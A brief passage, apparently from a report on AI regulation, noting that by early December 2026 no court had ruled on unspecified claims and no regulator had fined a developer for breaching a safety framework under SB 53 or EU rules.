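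No court had ruled on any of these claims by early December 2026. No regulator appears to have announced a fine against a developer for breaking a safety framework by then, under either SB 53, which had been in force for eleven months, or the EU's rules, which had allowed fines for four months.
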